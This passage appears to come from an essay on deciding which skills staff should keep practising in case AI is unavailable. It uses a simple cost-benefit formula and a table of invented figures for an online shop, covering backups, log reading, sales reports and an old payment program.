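Here *n* is how many times a year someone will need the skill without AI, *h* is the harm if they fail, *g* is how much practice lowers their chance of failing, and *k* is the yearly cost of practice. If a skill fades slowly, people will usually manage without regular practice, so *g* is small. If it fades fast, *g* is larger, but people have to practise more often, which raises *k*.

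The table applies this to a company that runs an online shop, with invented numbers.

| Skill | *n* | *h* | *g* | Benefit before costs | *k* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring the shop from backups | 0.5 | £200,000 | 0.30 | £30,000 | £8,000 |
| Finding a fault in raw error logs | 4 | £20,000 | 0.25 | £20,000 | £5,000 |
| Writing a sales report | 10 | £200 | 0.10 | £200 | £3,000 |
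| Repairing an old payment program | 0.02 | £500,000 | 0.40 | £4,000 | £10,000 |

The company should practise restoring backups and reading logs, but it can let people forget how to write a sales report. Practising repairs to the old payment program isn't worth £10,000 a year either. It would still cost the company half a million pounds if the program failed, though, so the company needs another fallback, perhaps a contract with an outside specialist.

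The estimates for rare events will be rough. *n* is especially easy to underestimate if the company assumes that outages and emergencies happen independently. The calculation can also undervalue a skill with more than one use. An engineer who can read raw logs can work during an outage and is also more likely to notice when the AI's summary leaves something out.
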